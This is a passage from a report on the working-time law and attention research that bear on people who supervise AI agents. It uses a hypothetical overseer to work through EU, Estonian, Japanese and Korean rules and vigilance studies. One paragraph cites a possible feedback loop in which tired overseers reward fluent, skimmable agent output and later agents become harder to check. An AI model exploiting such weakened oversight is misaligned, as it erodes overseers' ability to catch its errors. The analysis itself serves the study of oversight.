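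These grades match the forms of supervision time fairly well. Quiet stretches of active watching resemble Arbeitsbereitschaft, a night in the employer's operations room would be Bereitschaftsdienst, and Ana's nights at home look like Rufbereitschaft. But EU law recognises only work and rest, so German courts still have to treat each hour as one or the other when they apply the limits. If the required response time is very short, what a contract calls Rufbereitschaft can count as working time.

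The grades are more useful for pay, because employers and unions can agree on a different rate for each. Littler's *Travel Time or Working Time* explains that Germany's Working Hours Act and the Court's case law determine which hours count for health and safety, while separate rules determine which hours an employer must pay for.

### The duty to keep records

These limits cannot protect employees if nobody knows how long they work. In *CCOO v Deutsche Bank* (2019), a Spanish trade union asked for a system to record the daily hours of the bank's staff. The bank's software recorded whole days of absence but not the hours people worked. The Court held that countries must make employers set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system that measures each worker's daily working time. Countries may decide what form it takes and adapt it to the size of the business.

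Ana's employer already has part of this record in the agents' logs, but they do not show how long she spent reading before she answered a request. If her standby is working time, the employer also has to record when it starts and ends.

Britain moved away from this duty in January 2024. Its employers now need only adequate records to show that they comply, and they do not have to record every worker's daily hours if they can show compliance in another way. UK courts may consider the Court's judgments from after 2020, including all the standby cases since *Matzak*, but are not bound by them. In 2021, Lewis Silkin expected these judgments to remain influential.

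### Exceptions for surveillance, autonomous staff and Estonian IT workers

Countries may exempt people whose working time is not measured or fixed in advance, or who can decide it for themselves. The Directive's examples include "managing executives or other persons with autonomous decision-taking powers". The exemption can cover nearly all the limits, including the 48-hour week, and the employer then does not have to record hours. It depends on control over one's own hours. Ana may have wide discretion over what her agents do, but her employer fixes her shift and her standby, so she should not be exempt. A founder who checks her own company's agents whenever she likes might be exempt.

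A narrower exception covers security and surveillance work that requires a permanent presence to protect property and people. The Directive names guards and caretakers. A lawyer could argue that someone who watches payment agents is protecting property, but Ana's nights in bed at home are harder to describe as a permanent presence. Another exception covers services and production that must run continuously, such as hospitals, telecommunications and industries that cannot interrupt work for technical reasons. An employer that can pause its agents at night would struggle to show that it belongs among those industries.

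These two exceptions allow departures from the rules on daily rest, breaks, weekly rest and night work, but not from the 48-hour week. The employer must normally give the employee an equivalent period of rest later. In *Jaeger*, the Court held that this rest must immediately follow the work it compensates for, so Ana's employer cannot let her missed rest build up and grant it in the summer. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some AI systems, does not suspend any of these rules.

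Estonia has made an exception to its on-call limits for work close to that of an AI overseer. Cobalt, a law firm, explains that Estonian employers must normally keep on-call time out of the daily and weekly rest periods. After an eight-hour day with a half-hour break and 11 hours of rest, only four and a half hours remain for on-call duty. Employers of IT staff found this too short for services that run all night. Estonia now lets them agree on longer on-call periods with full-time employees who keep IT services running or secure and can do so remotely.

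The exception limits on-call time to 130 hours in a calendar month and requires two weekends a month free of both work and on-call duty. The parties must agree on a reasonable response time. The employer must assess the health risks and pay at least 10 per cent of salary for waiting and the full salary for work during a call-out. Either side can end the arrangement with 30 days' notice.

Ana's present schedule would use up the monthly allowance in about nine working days. She might not qualify anyway, because supervising agents that pay invoices is finance work, even though it depends on IT. Someone who keeps the agents running would have a better claim to the exception. The EU test still applies despite the exception. If an Estonian employer required an answer within two minutes, the waiting would probably be working time under the Directive. Adding 130 hours of it a month to a full-time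 job would bring the total to about 70 hours a week.

### Ana's week under the Directive

Her employer cannot count only the 40 hours of her day shifts, because the time she spends on requests, call-outs and morning reviews is also working time on any view. The Directive would count at least all 48.75 hours of her activity, but whether her waiting time also counts is uncertain.

| What counts as working time | Hours per day | Hours over five days | Within 48 hours? |
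|---|---|---|---|
| Day shifts only | 8 | 40 | Yes |
| All activity | 9.75 | 48.75 | No |
| All activity and evening waiting | 15.25 | 76.25 | No |
| Every hour | 24 | 120 | No |

The second figure is over the limit by only 45 minutes, the length of one morning review. If the employer freed Ana from supervising her agents for a half-hour lunch each day, her total would fall to 46.25 hours, within the limit. If she had to keep her phone on the table and answer within two minutes, the Prague case suggests that lunch would still count as work. The employer could also use the averaging rule by having a colleague take over the evenings and nights one week in four, which would bring Ana's average to 47.5 hours.

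Her evenings are harder to classify. She has ten minutes to answer and gets six requests between 17:00 and 23:00, while the Offenbach firefighter was called out about once in every six standby periods. She cannot ignore any of the requests, and she never knows when the next will come. But she does not have to travel or put on a uniform, and a court may consider a five-minute answer negligible work. As with her American claim, the outcome probably depends on whether she can answer from her phone or needs a laptop. If she needs a laptop, the evening looks much more like working time.

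If the evenings count as working time, Ana's standby week comes to 76.25 hours, compared with 43.75 for a week with only day shifts and morning reviews. To stay within an average of 48 hours, she could do a standby week only one week in eight, so the employer would need eight people to share the duty she now does alone. A later response deadline, fewer requests or a separate evening shift would probably cost less.

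Her nights at home are likely to count as rest, except for the two call-outs. If she had to sleep in the operations room, each whole night would count as working time. She would then be a night worker and would far exceed the eight-hour average limit for night work.

Daily rest is a problem even if a court accepts all of Ana's waiting as rest. She needs 11 consecutive hours, and her morning review starts at 08:15, so her last work would have to end by 21:15. Requests arrive until 23:00, and even if none came after 21:15, a call-out at 03:00 would interrupt the rest. Read literally, "consecutive" means that the 11 hours restart after each interruption, so after a call-out that ended at 03:15, Ana could not return to work until 14:15.

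The Court does not seem to have decided whether this also applies to a call of a few minutes. An employer could argue that a single tap on a phone hardly disturbs an evening's rest. That argument is weak when a 15-minute call-out wakes someone, because the Directive describes adequate rest as long and continuous enough to keep tired workers from injuring themselves or others. A cautious employer would let Ana start late after a disturbed night and have a colleague cover the morning, or assign the night's standby to someone who does not work the next day.

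Changing the start time may not be enough if Ana is on standby every night from Monday to Friday. The Official Journal of the European Union notes that even when standby counts as rest, employers may not make it so long or frequent that it endangers workers' health, and they have to assess risks such as stress and burnout. Ana gets an uninterrupted 48 hours from Saturday morning to Monday morning, which satisfies the rule on weekly rest. Her employer would still have to show that she can recover from work during the five days when she is never off duty.

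## Laws that exempt monitoring as light work

In the European Union, Ana's employer must keep all her working time within an average of 48 hours a week. In Japan and South Korea, an hour can be working time without counting towards any weekly limit. Both countries generally treat waiting as work, but they let an employer apply for an exemption from the rules on hours if a job consists mainly of watching or waiting and causes little fatigue.

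The ordinary limit in both countries is eight hours a day and 40 a week, not counting breaks. South Korea's statute, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Labor Standards Act* (2024), counts necessary waiting time under the employer's direction as work. Japan does much the same through official guidance. A leaflet from the labour inspection office in the city of Fukui, 福井労働基準監督署's *労働時間・休憩時間・休日の適用除外について*, says that working time includes waiting for a telephone call or an emergency. 厚生労働省's *労働時間の認定に係る質疑応答・参考事例集の活用について* (2021), the labour ministry's guidance for officials who assess claims for illness caused by overwork, counts a break as working time if the employee must answer the phone, even if nobody calls.

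Article 41 of Japan's *Labor Standards Act* (1947), as translated by Japanese Law Translation, exempts anyone "engaged in monitoring or in intermittent labor" from the provisions on working hours, breaks and days off. Article 63 of the Korean Act does the same for "surveillance or intermittent work". Employers must first get permission, in Japan from the head of the local Labour Standards Inspection Office and in South Korea from the Minister of Employment and Labor, whose local offices examine the applications.

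An exempt employee in South Korea loses the limits on working hours, the extra pay for overtime and holiday work, the right to breaks and the weekly paid holiday. The Korean ministry's list does not include the night premium, which adds at least half the ordinary wage for work between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Japanese employers must still pay exempt employees a night premium and grant them annual leave, according to the 2025 and 2026 editions of a labour ministry handbook chapter, 厚生労働省's *労働時間、休憩、休日の適用除外*.

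### The exception for intermittent work

This kind of exemption is older than either statute. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week in its first convention, adopted in 1919. Article 6 let governments make permanent exceptions for people whose work was "essentially intermittent". In 1930, Convention 30 applied similar limits to commerce and offices, and gave caretakers and people who look after premises and warehouses as examples of such workers. It defined hours of work as time at the employer's disposal, so a caretaker's quiet hours counted as work. The exception only changed how many hours an employer could require.

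The conventions require governments to fix how many extra hours they allow. Japan's Article 41 and Korea's Article 63 go further, removing the limits and setting no new ones, so any ceiling depends on the officials who grant permission. Both statutes also exempt monitoring separately from intermittent work. This matters for overseers, because someone who watches a screen throughout a shift is not working intermittently. An employer would have to point to gaps in the work under the conventions, but can argue under the two statutes that the work itself is light.

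### How officials decide whether monitoring is light

Japan's main criteria date from 1947. According to the 2025 handbook's summary, inspectors may exempt employees whose main duty is to watch from a fixed post and who are normally under little physical or mental tension. They refuse exemptions for traffic monitoring, directing vehicles in car parks and other jobs with high mental tension. They also refuse exemptions for constantly monitoring instruments in industrial plants and similar places, and for work in dangerous or harmful surroundings.

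The rule on instruments is the most relevant to overseers. An employer cannot get an exemption for a control room operator, even if the operator sits still all night and every dial stays normal. The handbook lists this job separately from the high-tension jobs, so an inspector does not seem to need evidence of how tense the operator is or how often an alarm sounds.

The criteria for intermittent work are more numerical. Inspectors may exempt repair staff who are usually idle while they wait for breakdowns, and dormitory cooks who wait for about half their shift and actually work no more than eight hours. They may also exempt railway crossing keepers if no more than about ten trains a day pass in each direction. Employees who mix intermittent and ordinary work on the same day, or alternate between them from day to day, do not qualify.

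Sample application forms show the kind of job officials expect to exempt. In *監視・断続的労働に従事する者に対する適用除外許可申請書*, from Japan's labour ministry (厚生労働省), a factory applies to exempt four gatekeepers on 12-hour shifts. They receive visitors, check freight, sort time cards and patrol at night, and are active for five to six hours per shift. The Fukui labour bureau's (福井労働局) *監視又は断続的労働に従事する者に対する適用除外許可申請（添付資料）（記載例）* describes a 14-hour night shift with four and a half hours of activity and nine and a half of waiting, including a five-hour nap.

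Japanese employers with permission for intermittent work can also apply to pay less than the minimum wage. If an employee spends *C* hours of an *A*-hour shift waiting, the largest reduction, as a fraction of the minimum wage, is 0.4 × *C* ÷ *A*. Over the whole shift, this is equivalent to paying at least the full minimum wage for active hours and 60 per cent of it for waiting hours. For the 14-hour night in the Fukui sample, the employer could cut the hourly minimum by up to 27.1 per cent.

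A table from 厚生労働省, *労働基準法第41条の監視又は断続的労働に係る許可対象労働者のうち最低賃金法第8条に基づく適用除外許可の対象労働者の割合について* (2008), counts the workers covered by permits in 2006. Of 2,953 intermittent workers, 69 per cent also came under a minimum wage exemption, compared with 4.2 per cent of 263 monitoring workers. The small number of monitoring workers suggests that Japanese employers seldom sought or obtained that exemption for them.

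South Korea's criteria appear in its labour ministry's guideline for apartment guards, *｢공동주택 경비원의 감시・단속적 근로자 승인 판단 가이드라인｣ 마련・발표* (고용노동부, 2021). Officials ask whether the job as a whole is tiring enough to need the ordinary rules on hours. They may approve doorkeepers, guards and people who watch goods or meters for exemption, but not if the work involves such high mental tension that the employee cannot stop paying attention even for a moment. An approved monitor may spend no more than 12 hours a day under the employer's control or, under further conditions, may work 24-hour shifts on alternate days.

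Japan and South Korea seem to disagree about people who watch instruments. Japan does not exempt constant monitoring of plant instruments, while South Korea gives meter-watchers as an example of light work. The difference may be small if a Korean meter-watcher only takes a reading now and then. But a Korean official has to consider what would happen if the employee looked away, and so could exempt one person but not another who watches the same screen.

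Court rulings quoted in the Korean guideline give some idea of which monitoring jobs qualify for the exemption. In 1993 the Supreme Court accepted that the head of a factory's guards was a low-fatigue monitor, because he spent most of his time in the guardroom supervising the others. In 2019 a court in Daegu rejected the exemption for guards at a power plant, whose work it regarded as involving high mental tension. The guards moved between posts about every two hours and checked an average of 106 people and 41 vehicles each weekday. They had to enter visitors' details while watching the screens, and investigate on camera or in person when an alarm went off.

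Both countries assume that quiet watching is not very tiring, although research on attention gives reason to doubt it.

### Where Ana's work would fall

An inspector in Japan would probably refuse to exempt Ana's active watching, since a screen showing 12 running agents is much like a panel of plant instruments. In South Korea, her employer could argue that little goes wrong if she looks away for a few minutes, because agents cannot make large payments until she approves them. But an employer that tells the labour office that her attention may lapse cannot easily tell an auditor that she watches the agents continuously.

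Approval work is harder to describe as monitoring, because Ana has to judge each request. Korean officials accept other tasks alongside monitoring if they are short and irregular. They may refuse the exemption if those tasks take up a substantial part of the job, or if even brief tasks put the employee under great strain. Approving routine invoices might be allowed, but it is less clear whether the risk of approving a fraudulent transfer would count as great strain, because the ministry's example combines very high tension with a risk of injury.

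Her later review is ordinary desk work. In Japan, doing 45 minutes of it each morning would be another reason not to treat her as an intermittent worker. A Korean official would add it to her total workload.

Standby fits Japan's exemption for intermittent workers best, but Ana doesn't qualify because she also works an ordinary day shift. Japan has a separate permit for regular staff who stay at the workplace after hours to answer calls, make rounds or wait for emergencies. They must have almost nothing to do and a proper place to sleep. They normally do no more than one night a week, and for each night the employer must pay at least a third of the average daily wage of the staff on the rota. If Ana's colleagues also earned $320 a day, that would be about $107 a night.

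Tokushima prefecture's guide for hospitals, *医療機関における宿日直許可*, suggests that Ana's evenings would not qualify for a permit and her nights might nearly qualify. Inspectors do not grant permits for answering customers' calls in the hours next to the working day. One large emergency hospital therefore applied only for the period from 23:00 to 08:30, when few patients came in, and treated 17:00 to 23:00 as overtime. At a psychiatric hospital that got a permit, the night doctor made a half-hour round and saw about one patient for 32 minutes, which is more work than Ana's two 15-minute call-outs.

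Five nights a week would still exceed the usual limit, and the permit is for staff who wait on the employer's premises. Because Ana sleeps at home, a Japanese official would first have to decide whether she is under her employer's direction during the quiet hours.

An employee who only waits for agents' alarms at night would be a much better candidate for exemption. She would resemble the repair staff whom Japanese inspectors may exempt, or the South Korean building engineers who wait for breakdowns. Korean officials require such employees to be active for no more than eight hours and no more than half the shift. If her nights were like those in the Fukui sample, she could meet this test while working five 14-hour nights a week, or 70 hours. The exemption therefore favours employers who separate night standby from daytime supervision, but it also lets them schedule very long night shifts.

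### The guards at the nuclear plants

Official approval does not protect an employer if the actual work is not light. On 8 February 2024, South Korea's Supreme Court ruled on this issue in a case about guards at nuclear power plants. *청원경찰이 정신적육체적 피로가 적은 ‘감시적 근로자’로 승인받았더라도 실제 근무형태가 그렇지 않다면*, a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, sets out the history.

The guards worked 10 hours one day and 14 hours the following night, then had a day off, an average of 56 hours a week. The labour authorities approved them as low-fatigue monitors at the end of 2007. Their employer paid a fixed amount meant to cover 48 hours of overtime a month, and nothing more for ordinary overtime.

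In March 2012 the authorities cancelled the approval because they no longer considered the work light. An administrative appeals commission thought the guards' duties had been less demanding in 2007, so it did not make the cancellation retroactive. The guards then sued for overtime pay covering September 2010 to November 2013.

The first court held that the guards were exempt until the cancellation and had a right to overtime after it. The appeal court held that they had never been low-fatigue monitors, but rejected their claim because it considered the fixed overtime payment valid. The Supreme Court agreed that the work was not light, because the guards had to patrol and keep watch constantly and intensively, and the law required them to undergo systematic, demanding training. The court also held that the fixed payment was invalid to the extent that it was less than the statute required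 for the hours they actually worked. A 56-hour week includes 16 hours of overtime, or about 69 a month, so payment for 48 would leave about 21 hours a month unpaid.

These guards patrolled in person, so the ruling does not settle whether watching a screen is light work. But it does show that an old approval may not protect an employer. If an employer got approval for an overseer with three agents and later gave her 12, a court could look at the work she does now. Her training might also count against the exemption, because an employer that prepares its overseers thoroughly for emergencies would find it harder to argue that their job is undemanding.

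### Breaks on paper

The exemption has had its largest documented effect on South Korea's apartment guards. The country's labour ministry, 고용노동부 (2021), cited a 2020 Korea Labor Institute survey of 351 apartment complexes in a reform plan. Of the guards in the survey, 93.7 per cent had official approval as exempt workers, and 89.3 per cent worked 24-hour shifts every other day, an average of 84 hours on site a week.

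Exempt guards still earn wages for their working hours, but not for their breaks. The ministry found that employers often lengthened guards' breaks without shortening their time on site, to keep pay increases as small as possible. Adding two hours of break to each 24-hour shift removes an average of seven paid hours a week, but the guard's day off starts no earlier. The ministry also found that some guards had to patrol during their breaks or could not tell when a break began.

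About 30 former guards at Apgujeong Hyundai, an apartment complex in Seoul, sued over such breaks, which made up six hours of their 24-hour duty. According to Baek's *Court Orders Payment of 700 Million Won to Security Guards*, the guards said they had stayed in the guard post during these hours, received instructions by radio, stored parcels, sorted recycling and managed parking. The first court found too little evidence that the breaks were work, and awarded them only about 20 million won on other grounds.

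The Seoul High Court reversed this in March 2021 and awarded them about 737 million won, or roughly 25 million each. It relied on the guards' duty logs, which did not clearly separate breaks from work and recorded patrols and cleaning even at normal mealtimes. In August the Supreme Court upheld the award except for part of the interest. According to Kim's *Supreme Court*, the court defined a break as time in which workers are free from the employer's supervision and can do as they like. The guards had to stay at their posts in uniform to deal with residents' complaints.

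An exemption from the limits on hours would not have defeated this claim, because exempt work is still not rest. The records also miscounted the guards' breaks, showing six hours of rest that the guards did not have. An agent's log could serve the same purpose as the guards' duty logs if it showed that Ana approved payments during her lunch break.

### The reforms of 2021

The ministry's plan of February 2021 addressed several weaknesses in the approval system: approvals never expired, an employer that lost one could reapply immediately, and many guards did not know they were exempt. It proposed limiting approvals to three years and making repeat offenders wait before reapplying.

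New rules took effect on 25 October 2021. Breaks must now total less than working hours, unless long breaks are unavoidable and the employee may leave the site. Employers must take steps such as posting the break times outside the guard post, switching off its lights and informing residents. They must give exempt employees an average of at least four days off a month, and state the exemption in the contract or a similar document. They must also provide a quiet place to rest, kept at 18 to 22 degrees in winter and 20 to 28 in summer, with room to lie down at night. Officials may cancel an approval if an employer violates the conditions. The changes the ministry announced in October did not include the three-year expiry.

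The guideline also changed how officials assess guards' other tasks. Moon, in *Security Guard Rest Facilities and Working Conditions Specified*, reports that officials previously checked only whether guards did anything besides watching. Now they have to consider how tiring all the tasks are together. This follows the purpose of the exemption more closely, but gives officials more room to approve guards who regularly do other work.

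The cap on breaks is weak because a 24-hour shift can still include almost 12 hours of unpaid break, twice as much as the Apgujeong guards had. The new criteria also bind only employers that applied for approval after the rules took effect. For those with existing approvals, the ministry told its inspectors to recommend changes when they had the opportunity.

Shorter shifts would help more, and the ministry's February plan described complexes that had introduced them. At one, 14 guards switched from 24-hour shifts to working from 06:00 to 22:00 on alternate days. Two guards stayed each night in rotation, so each guard did one night a week. That schedule cuts a guard's time on site from 84 hours a week to about 64. Another complex split 24 guards into eight who only guarded, still on exempt 24-hour shifts, and 16 caretakers who worked days under the ordinary rules.

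It is unclear how far such changes have spread or whether guards now get more rest. In 2021 the ministry said that few complexes had redesigned their shifts and that it still had to verify the effects.

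## What long watching and being on call do to attention

The Japanese and South Korean exemptions are based on the assumption that quiet watching is not very tiring. Psychologists have tested that idea since the Second World War, and most of their results contradict it. But the tasks in those experiments were much simpler than an overseer's job, and a very large study of people who read mammograms found no clear decline in their performance as they worked.

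### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find how long a radar operator's shift should be.

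Mackworth built a test as dull as watching a radar screen. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps.

Participants on a two-hour watch noticed roughly 85 per cent of the skips in the first half-hour and 75 per cent in the second. After that the rate fell only slowly. Others took a half-hour break after their first half-hour, which restored their performance completely. Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for the fall in detection of rare signals as time on task (time spent watching or reviewing without a break) grows. If Ana watched her 12 agents for eight hours without stopping and her attention followed the same curve, she would spend the last seven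 and a half hours past the steep drop.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. He told one group to watch the clock while they waited for instructions by telephone. Waiting lowered their overall performance, but performance rose sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. He told another group to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, treats the telephone call as a helpful interruption, because Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. It also describes a later experiment in which a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. When overseers miss an error, telling them to concentrate is probably the wrong remedy.

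### Why people miss more as they go on

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed behavioural experiments, measurements of brain activity and people's own ratings in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), and concluded that watching for signals is demanding. Many psychologists had thought it was undemanding and that people missed signals because too little stimulation made them drowsy. Vigilance tasks left people less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task was harder. Grier (2003) sets out the two main explanations for the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time. Either prolonged effort drains a limited capacity for attention, or a repetitive task with long gaps between signals stops holding people's attention and their minds wander.

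Workload ratings support the view that watching takes effort. The NASA Task Load Index asks people to rate a task's mental demand, time pressure, effort and other burdens, and combines the answers into a score out of 100. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* cites an analysis in which 174 monitoring tasks averaged about 52, compared with about 42 for driving a car. The ranges overlap, so some monitoring is easier than some driving, but few employers would consider driving a rest. These scores make it hard to assume that monitoring is generally light, although they don't measure how tired a guard or an overseer is after a 12-hour shift.

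Someone who misses a signal may not have seen it, or may have seen something and decided not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these cases by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. It measures a person's sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from everything else, as

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

where *H* is the share of signals the person reports, *F* is the share of harmless events reported by mistake, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an overseer stops 84 per cent of an agent's faulty actions early in her shift, and also stops 2.3 per cent of its harmless ones. Her *d′* is 1 − (−2), or 3. Two hours later she stops 69 per cent of the faulty actions and 0.6 per cent of the harmless ones, which gives 0.5 − (−2.5), again 3. She can tell good actions from bad ones as well as before, but she now wants stronger evidence before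 she intervenes.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes causes the decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe two papers from that year, one of which attributed it to growing caution and the other to a loss of sensitivity. Some researchers later proposed that caution matters more when events come slowly and lost sensitivity matters more when they come fast, but recent work has challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity. People may also look away or daydream for a while, making neither correct reports nor false alarms. This is hard to distinguish statistically from a mixture of the other two changes.

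The right remedy for an employer depends on the cause. If overseers grow reluctant to intervene, making agents easy to stop and not blaming people for false alarms would help. If they look away, they need breaks or a different task.

It is also unclear how watching many things at once affects attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people monitored three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout. Ana's 12 agents fall within that range. Even if her detection rate holds steady, it can still be poor, so a lack of decline would not show that the variety keeps her alert. People also detect fewer signals, and decline more, when events follow each other quickly, even if the proportion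 of signals stays the same. Agents that act faster than a person can read are likely to worsen both problems.

### Do real jobs show the same decline?

Some researchers doubted the laboratory findings early on. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and complained that the decline in detection during a watch was "more presumed than established". Most participants had little practice, and few experimenters had checked before the watch how well people could detect the signal. Teichner still found a decline, but for stationary signals it was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals partly to tired eyes.

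Breast screening provides the best evidence against a large decline in attention during real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* covers 360 specialists who examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 0.82 per cent of the women, so the signals were about as rare as the skips on Mackworth's clock. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly as they read 200 women's mammograms after a break, and they became faster.

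The study estimated that every five additional women multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, the odds would fall by about 8 per cent, with an interval from a 21 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. Mackworth's drop from 85 to 75 per cent was about a 47 per cent fall in the odds. The screening data are therefore consistent with a small decline, but not with one as large as his.

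The difference may arise because a mammogram doesn't change while the specialist looks at it, each one requires a decision, and a specialist who feels tired can slow down. An overseer who reviews a log after the agent has finished works in much the same way, but one who watches a running agent has to keep up with it, as Mackworth's participants had to keep up with the clock.

Even in screening, people can be less tired without being measurably more accurate. *Take a break* studied radiologists who read three-dimensional mammograms for two hours. Those who had a break felt less tired, and their blinking showed fewer signs of fatigue. The break made no significant difference to their accuracy, perhaps because they were experienced and the session was short. An employer that looked only at accuracy could conclude that its staff didn't need the break.

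Air traffic control is closer to active watching. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a 2026 systematic review, links lapses of attention across accident and incident records to late responses and missed conflicts between aircraft. Controllers become less alert when traffic is light, perform worse when it suddenly increases, and respond more slowly when automation handles the routine work. These records show that lapses matter, but they can't separate the effect of time on task from those of night work, fatigue or heavy traffic. The evidence on office work is even less certain. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* suggests that people may become more likely to download malware as they work through an inbox, but treats this as an open research question and notes that many laboratory tasks are unusually boring.

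### Rare faults

People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if they have just started work. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for target objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained a target, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when about one in a hundred did.

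The effect means that a reviewer catches a smaller share of a reliable agent's errors, but the result is not necessarily less safe. Suppose Ana reviews 1,000 of her agents' payments and misses errors at the same rates. If 100 payments are wrong, she misses 16 of them. If the agents improve and only 10 are wrong, she misses 3, although she now catches 70 per cent of the errors instead of 84. An employer that still used 84 per cent in its risk assessment would overestimate how well she catches errors. If the remaining errors were also the largest or best hidden, the improvement in the agents could reduce the harm by less than it seems.

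Breaks alone are unlikely to solve this problem, because it does not depend on being tired, but more frequent signals might help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more, even when signals became rare. An employer could therefore plant known errors among an agent's actions to train overseers and measure how many errors they catch.

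### Underload and over-trust

An overseer with almost nothing to do may become drowsy or lose interest. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) explains that people perform attention tasks poorly when their arousal, the body's general readiness to react, is either too low or too high. So giving Ana fewer agents will not always improve her attention. At three in the morning, she might do worse with one silent agent than with several busy ones. This is compatible with the finding that watching is hard work, since staying awake at a quiet screen can take a good deal of effort.

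Over-trust, by contrast, develops when automation works so well that people stop checking it. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, summarise earlier research that found that the effect is stronger when people have several tasks at once and when the system's reliability stays constant. For example, the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was looking away from the road. Even a fresh, alert overseer can trust an agent too much, because she has learned from months of good results that checking rarely finds a problem.

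Too many false alarms produce the opposite problem. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them and considered 83 per cent to be false. In hospitals, between 85 and 99.4 per cent of alarms are invalid. Staff learn to ignore the kinds of alarm that are usually harmless, which is reasonable most of the time but can lead them to miss a real one. If Ana's employer sets its agents' limits very tightly so that she sees every doubtful payment, she may learn to ignore the requests.

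Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts to the operator's capacity. On a submarine, for example, a system would estimate the crew's workload from the vessel's depth, manoeuvres and nearby traffic, and withhold minor alerts when the crew is busy. They have not yet tested whether those data predict how well people review alerts. They acknowledge that an operator who sees fewer alerts might come to approve whatever the system does, so they would keep every withheld alert for audit and regularly require a person to review a sample.

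### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, brought several of these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not automate. Operators then have to monitor a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they can, and take over when it fails.

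Both tasks become harder as the machine improves. Operators who seldom control the process by hand lose the skill to do so. They also know less about its current state, because they have not been making the decisions that led to it. They usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

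Training takes time that wouldn't appear in the agent's log or a count of approvals. If Ana processes some invoices by hand every month to stay familiar with the work, she isn't supervising during those hours, but her supervision depends on that practice.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using and supervising agents weakens the abilities that the job requires. Users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and judge its requests at the same time, so they fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also grow distant from the code, which makes even simple faults harder to find.

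The damage could then spread to the agents. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. A tired overseer who approves anything fluent would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version would be harder to check, and its overseer would approve even more of its work. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and whether it happens depends on how each developer uses the approval data.

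They answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Practice does help with some monitoring. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people who had practised a task until it became automatic did not get worse at it over time. This is more encouraging for familiar errors, such as a duplicated invoice, than for the unforeseen errors that an employer most needs a person to notice.

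Mitchell and colleagues do not accept that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that users rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more because of them, even when the explanations are wrong. They also argue that well-aligned agents will still need oversight, because current safety rules require it and training on people's preferences cannot replace it if the people giving feedback are worn out.

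Their paper argues from other people's research, much of it about users who write essays, consult chatbots or operate older kinds of automation. It makes a good case that the danger is real, but does not measure how fast an overseer's ability declines or how much of it returns after a rest. If the decline comes mainly from a long session, shorter shifts would help. If people lose their skills over months, rest will not restore those skills, and they need to practise the work without an agent.

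### What people who oversee AI report

The best-known figures on fatigue from AI come from a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, described in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). People whose work with AI required a high degree of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload (Rogelberg, *'AI brain fry' is real*, 2026). Of those who used AI, 14 per cent said they had experienced the kind of mental fatigue the researchers asked about (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

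Some respondents described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them step away from their computers. Among those who reported brain fry, 34 per cent intended to leave their company, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Respondents said their productivity rose when they used up to three AI tools and fell with four or more.

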